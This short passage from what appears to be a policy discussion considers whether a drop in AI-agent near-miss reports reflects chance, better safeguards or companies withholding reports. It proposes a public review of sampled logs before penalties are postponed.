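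If near-miss reports fell from 40 a quarter to 15 while companies used AI agents as much as before, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A fall from 10 to 6 could easily be chance, so a small scheme may need to compare whole years. Analysts should also ask engineers what has changed, since better safeguards could reduce the number too. If the law automatically postponed the next penalties whenever reports fell sharply, companies could delay the penalties by withholding reports. It would be safer to require a public review, in which the host body checks a sample of logs before anyone decides whether to postpone them.
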